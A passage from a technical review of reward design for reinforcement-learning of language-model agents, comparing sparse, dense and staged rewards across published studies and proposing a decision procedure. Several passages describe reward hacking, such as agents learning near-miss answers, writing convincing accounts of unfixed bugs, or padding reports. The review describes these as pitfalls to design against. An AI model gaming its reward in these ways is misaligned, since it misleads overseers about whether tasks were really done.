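RLOO gained 20 points from the denser reward and nothing more from the densest. PPO did best with the densest reward, but with the middle one it did no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that reward density should suit the algorithm and warn that poorly designed intermediate rewards can add noise.

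With 100 test games, luck in the games could explain a difference of up to about 13 or 14 points between two results in this range. PPO's fall from 41% to 29% is within that margin, but its best result and both of RLOO's gains over the sparse reward are outside it. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so differences between seeds could still explain some of the pattern.

On SWE-Gym, the same researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and four different rewards. The untrained model scored 4%. A reward for passing the full test suite gave 4.2%, and a reward equal to the share of tests passed gave 22%. Rewards based on test suites written by the language models CodeRM-8B and GPT-4.1 gave 7.2% and 9.3%. Wang and Ammanabrolu infer that complex tasks need fine-grained rewards, and that executed tests are far better than model-based rewards.

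The data don't fully support either conclusion, because the evaluation used only 25 tasks. If the agent attempted each task once, solving one is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%, and solving five or six is compatible with one of roughly 10% to 40%. The results for GPT-4.1's tests and the full-suite reward differ by about one task.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The results table labels them success rates, but the description of the experiments calls SWE-Gym results "test suite passing ratios". The reported figures include 4.2%, 7.2%, 9.3% and 22%, which can't be success rates from one attempt at each of 25 tasks, because those would be multiples of 4%. Repeated attempts could produce such figures, but so could averages of the share of tests passed. If they are averages, training with the test-share reward directly optimized the evaluation metric. The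 appendix does not clarify which measure was used, but rescoring the saved rollouts to count only complete passes would settle the question without new training.

The appendix does show that the sparse reward provided little training signal. The default group size was four, so at the initial success rate of 4%, only about 15% of groups would be informative. At that group size, fifteen passes over 90 tasks produce 5,400 rollouts, fewer than CANOPY used in two training steps. About 216 of them would succeed at the initial rate.

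Since both models only wrote tests, the comparison with model-based rewards provides little evidence about graders that judge the agent's work directly. It does suggest that a designer who already has the developers' tests shouldn't replace them with model-written ones.

### What an accurate progress score can do

Clay and colleagues compared sparse and dense rewards on two tasks small enough to control closely. In both tasks, the model writes a single answer, so neither involves an agent.

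In one task, the model has to produce a line from a film word for word. The sparse reward requires the exact line, while the dense reward measures how many characters the model would have to change to match it. The other task is a single competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy an equation. Its dense reward gives partial credit for five milestones, which a 32-billion-parameter model checks after each attempt. For some runs, the researchers first trained the model towards or away from the right answer to change its starting success rate.

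| Task and model | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Competition problem, ordinary model | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Competition problem, trained towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Competition problem, trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

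The dense reward helped most where the model rarely succeeded and made little difference where it already succeeded often. On the competition problem, it raised the success rate from 3.9% to 92.2%. But the model was trained and tested on that same problem, with milestones written only for it. The result shows what a nearly perfect progress score can achieve, and most designers can't expect as much from theirs.

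The sparse reward sometimes worked despite a low starting rate. It failed on the competition problem, which started at 3.9%, but succeeded on the film line, which started at 3.5%, after about 40 steps without visible progress. Anyone who stopped the pilot at step 30 would have rejected a reward that later worked almost perfectly.

The model that started at 0% never solved the problem, although its dense reward rose to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps, but it may instead have settled on the answer 118, a known near miss that also earns 0.6.

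Dense rewards can also teach a model to produce answers that are almost right instead of exactly right. After initial training on the film line, Qwen3-1.7B produced fewer exact copies with the dense reward than with the sparse one. The line has 68 characters, so a copy with one wrong character still receives a dense reward of about 0.985.

### Dense and sparse rewards with small groups

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using agents that plan trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. An agent searches for flights, hotels and so on, then writes an itinerary. A program checks the itinerary against common-sense rules and the customer's requirements, and the plan succeeds only if it meets all of them.

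Models of three sizes first imitated 1,198 successful rollouts by a larger model, because they had almost never succeeded on their own. They then trained on about 1,000 tasks using GRPO with a group size of eight. The dense reward sums all the evaluation scores, including the share of rules met. A coarser reward counts only whether the plan meets every rule in a category and whether it succeeds overall. The staged reward starts dense and becomes sparse. The table shows success on 1,000 test tasks, and the last column gives the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks not used in training.

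| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model | Question answering, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after imitation) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Coarser | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged rewards, that the largest model does best with a dense reward, and that a purely sparse reward is suboptimal. The differences are too small to support all three conclusions. On 1,000 tasks, two results can differ by about 4 points by chance alone, and the sparse reward is within 3.3 points of the best reward at every model size. The clearest difference is that the 7B model did 5.8 points worse with the staged reward than with the dense one.

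A pilot should include a few tasks outside the training domain if the agent will have to do other work. The dense reward gave the 7B model its best travel plans but lowered its question-answering score (last column) by 5 points, while the coarser reward raised that score slightly. The staged reward gave the 1.5B model its best travel results but its worst question-answering score.

### Why published comparisons disagree

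The next table shows the main comparisons. The shares of informative groups are calculated as if all tasks were equally hard, so the real shares are probably lower.

| Study | Success before training | Group size | Informative groups at the start | Result, sparse reward | Result, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | 23% | 32 | nearly all | 79.5% | 77.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 7B | 20% | 8 | 83% | 60.9% | 62.8% |
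| Wu and colleagues, 1.5B | 7% | 8 | 44% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, 9B | about 10% or lower | 24 | unknown | 6% | 7% |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu, SWE-Gym | 4% | 4 | 15% | 4.2% | 22% |
| Clay and colleagues, competition problem | 4% | not stated | unknown | 10.2% | 92.2% |

Base success rate and group size explain much of the disagreement. Together with the length of training, they determine how many successes the agent can learn from. At their initial success rates, Wu and colleagues' smallest model would have produced about 2,800 successes during training, CANOPY's model about 59,000, and Wang and Ammanabrolu's about 216. The dense reward made little difference in the first two cases and apparently a large one in the third.

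Pu and colleagues tested partial credit only with groups of 32. Wu and colleagues used groups of eight, and their travel agents gained little or nothing from a dense reward. The agents' starting success rates of 7 to 20% were apparently high enough for the sparse reward to work, so small groups may need partial credit only on harder tasks.

The quality of the progress measure matters most when successes are scarce, because the measure supplies nearly all of the signal. The milestones for the competition problem led directly to the answer. TEV's score is also exact, yet its agent solved hardly any more tasks than before. Hu and colleagues tested the agent on new tasks of a similar kind, whereas Clay and colleagues tested on the training problem itself.

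The choice of algorithm can affect results more than the choice of reward. With the same reward and the same simple TextWorld tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 15% to 88% with PPO, 51% with RLOO and 18% with GRPO. The studies also differ in their penalties and in whether the model was first trained to imitate successful rollouts. Zhang declines to rank credit-assignment methods across papers, partly because the papers' budgets and baselines differ, and the same caution applies to ranking rewards across these studies.

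### Ways of combining rewards

#### Rewarding steps only when the task succeeds

The safest combination adds step rewards only to rollouts that pass the final check, so an agent can't gain by collecting step rewards without finishing the task. But if every rollout in a group fails, they all still get the same reward, so this method doesn't help an agent that never succeeds. It is more useful late in training, to distinguish clean successes from clumsy ones.

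Under GRPO, even a tiny bonus can then have a large effect. Suppose all four of the bug-fixing agent's rollouts succeed, and one earns 1.01 instead of 1 because it took fewer turns. Its advantage is +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, the same values as if those three had failed. The designer can avoid this by ignoring differences below a threshold or by not dividing by the standard deviation.

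The only direct evidence comes from Kwok and colleagues' experiments, in which bonuses for successful attempts helped a simulated robot and sped up training on mathematics problems. Neither task involved a language agent acting over many turns.

#### Giving progress a small weight

In TEV, progress counts for at most a quarter as much as passing. Suppose one of four rollouts passes and the other three fail with progress scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The advantages are about +1.71 for the success and −0.37, −0.57 and −0.77 for the failures. Training makes all three failures less likely, but it penalizes the one with a progress score of 0.8 least.

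If the successful rollout had also failed and made no progress, the near miss would get +1.51 regardless of the weight the designer had chosen for progress. To keep progress a minor influence in groups where every rollout fails, the designer has to normalize the two rewards separately and then apply the weight, as CovGPO does with its novelty bonus.

Clay and colleagues used unequal weights for their five milestones, from 0.05 for the early ones to 0.25 for the last, because they thought equal weights might lead a model to stop after three steps. They also subtracted 0.3 when a model looped without reaching the right answer. Both precautions are sensible, but the researchers tested no other weights, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

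#### Dense early, sparse late

There is only weak evidence for switching from a dense reward to a sparse one partway through training. The switch should combine their strengths, because a dense reward helps most before the agent succeeds, and the film-line experiment shows how it can hold back an agent that already does. With Wu and colleagues' staged reward, the two smaller models scored 1.1 and 3.3 points higher than with the sparse reward throughout, but the largest scored 3.9 points lower. Zhou and Li's MVPO, which gives progress less weight as success rises, improved on its baseline, but they changed more than the schedule, so the schedule may not explain the improvement.

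If a designer switches to the sparse reward partway through training, the agent's success rate is a better trigger than a fixed step number. The designer can record the sparse reward from the start without training on it, then switch once about half of the groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. With groups of eight and tasks of equal difficulty, that happens at a success rate of about 8%. With PPO, the switch may cause a temporary setback because the critic has learned to predict the old rewards.

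#### Separate scores for separate turns

A designer who has step rewards can add them into one total for the rollout or assign each to its own turn. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, on a two-turn task in which a 7-billion-parameter model searches Wikipedia and then answers a question. They gave intermediate rewards for a working search call and for search results that contained the answer.

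When only the final result was rewarded, the model stopped making working search calls, and the share of answers it got exactly right fell from 4.7% before training to zero. That share reached 33% when all rewards were added into one total, and 50% when the search turn had a separate advantage. The training curves are averages over ten runs, which makes the finding more reliable than most in this field.

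The increase from 33% to 50% may come from normalization as well as timing. The per-turn method normalizes each kind of reward separately, so a search reward worth a fraction of the reward for a correct answer can influence the search turn just as much.

This method also doesn't extend to long tasks. It needs a full group of alternatives at every turn, so the number of rollouts grows exponentially with the number of turns. With groups of eight, a 40-turn task would take 8³⁹ rollouts, or about 10³⁵. PPO avoids this problem by using a critic. Wei and colleagues report that on search tasks, PPO with a language model scoring each turn gave the most correct answers of all the methods they compared.

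#### Tests where possible, graders for the rest

Many tasks have parts that code can check and parts that it can't. Suppose the bug-fixing agent must also explain the bug, and its reward is 0.7 for passing the tests plus up to 0.3 for the explanation. In a group where every patch fails, only the explanation scores differ, so GRPO trains the agent to write convincing accounts of bugs it hasn't fixed. Giving credit for the explanation only when the tests pass prevents this.

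A grader can also recheck patches that have passed the tests. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 5% of failures, while the grader wrongly passes 10% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. If their errors are independent, only 0.5% of failures pass both. When 5% of attempts succeed, adding the grader raises the share of rewards that go to real fixes from 51% to 90%. The true gain would probably be smaller, since a patch plausible enough to pass weak tests may also get past the grader. The grader adds little compute because it runs only on patches that pass the tests, about a tenth of all attempts.

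### A decision procedure

The order of the steps matters, because each one can make the next unnecessary.

1. Define success, and let code check as much of it as possible. Use a grader for the remainder.
2. Audit the check and repair it before comparing anything else.
3. Measure the success rate in each band of difficulty, and calculate how many groups would be informative at an affordable group size.
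4. If about half of them would be, train on the final result alone. Wu and colleagues' smallest model learned well from a sparse reward with an estimated 44%.
5. If far fewer would be, try larger groups, easier tasks and demonstrations. Then add a progress score, if the designer can define one that code can check. Add a novelty bonus only if the agent keeps repeating itself and nothing succeeds.
6. Screen the candidates on saved rollouts and run a pilot that includes the sparse reward. Keep the simplest reward unless another beats it by more than the variation between runs.

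#### The bug-fixing agent

Suppose a designer sorts 300 training tasks into three bands by the number of lines the original fix changed. Sixteen attempts at each task show success rates of 20% on 60 small fixes, 2.5% on 120 medium ones and zero on 120 large ones. The average is 5%. If every task had that success rate, 56% of groups of 16 attempts would be informative. Calculating each band separately gives only about 33%.

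The designer first checks the tasks that the agent never solves, because faulty tests are common among them. They read the failing assertions, repair or remove the tasks whose tests are wrong, and set aside any remaining sound tasks until the agent has improved. On the other 180 tasks, about 54% of groups would be informative, so a sparse reward is a reasonable starting point.

The obvious alternative adds partial credit for passing the three tests that failed at the start, provided that all seven regression tests still pass. The designer normalizes this credit separately and gives it a small weight. The credit applies only to the medium fixes, where about a third of groups would at first contain both a success and a failure, and it stops once half of them do. It takes almost no compute. Turn-by-turn grading would be worth considering only if a rollout cost far more than 2 cents.

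Three runs of each of the two candidates, at 20,000 rollouts per run, take 120,000 rollouts, which cost $2,400 at 2 cents each or $120,000 at $1 each. At the higher price, the designer could start with one run of each and pay for repeats only if the results are close. The designer compares the candidates by how many bugs from other repositories the trained agents fix completely, using tests that neither candidate used. If partial credit wins by 3 points but runs with the same reward also differ by that much, the designer keeps the sparse reward.

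#### A research report without tests

Suppose an agent has 40 turns to search the web and write a five-page report on whether a city's congestion charge has reduced traffic. A program can confirm that the agent opened every page it cites, that each quotation appears word for word on the cited page, and that the report keeps to the length limit, but no test suite can decide whether the report is good. A grader therefore judges whether the sources support the claims, whether the report covers the main evidence, and whether the conclusion follows. The grader should receive the text of the cited pages so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

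The reward is 0 if the report contains an invented quotation, and the rubric score otherwise. This rule alone would teach the agent to stop quoting, so the rubric must also require a source for every main claim. The rubric also needs to penalize errors and padding, because one that mostly rewards content encourages longer and less accurate reports.

The main problem here is that comparisons between attempts may be wrong, not that successes are scarce. Rubric scores nearly always differ within a group, so the learner has something to compare from the first step, and progress or novelty rewards would mostly add cost. The designer should spend the money on a stronger grader and human labels instead, and can mix in research questions with known answers, where a program can check the result and even whether a search found it.

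The pilot would train one agent with a cheap grader and another with a stronger one, at equal total cost. Experts then compare pairs of reports on the same question, one from each agent, without knowing which agent wrote which. If they prefer one agent's reports in 60 of 100 pairs, the true preference could be between about 50% and 70%. If they prefer the same share of 200 pairs, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. At half an hour per pair and 180 dollars an hour, 200 comparisons cost 18,000 dollars. A designer who can't afford that can use fewer pairs, but the pilot will then detect only a large difference between the graders.
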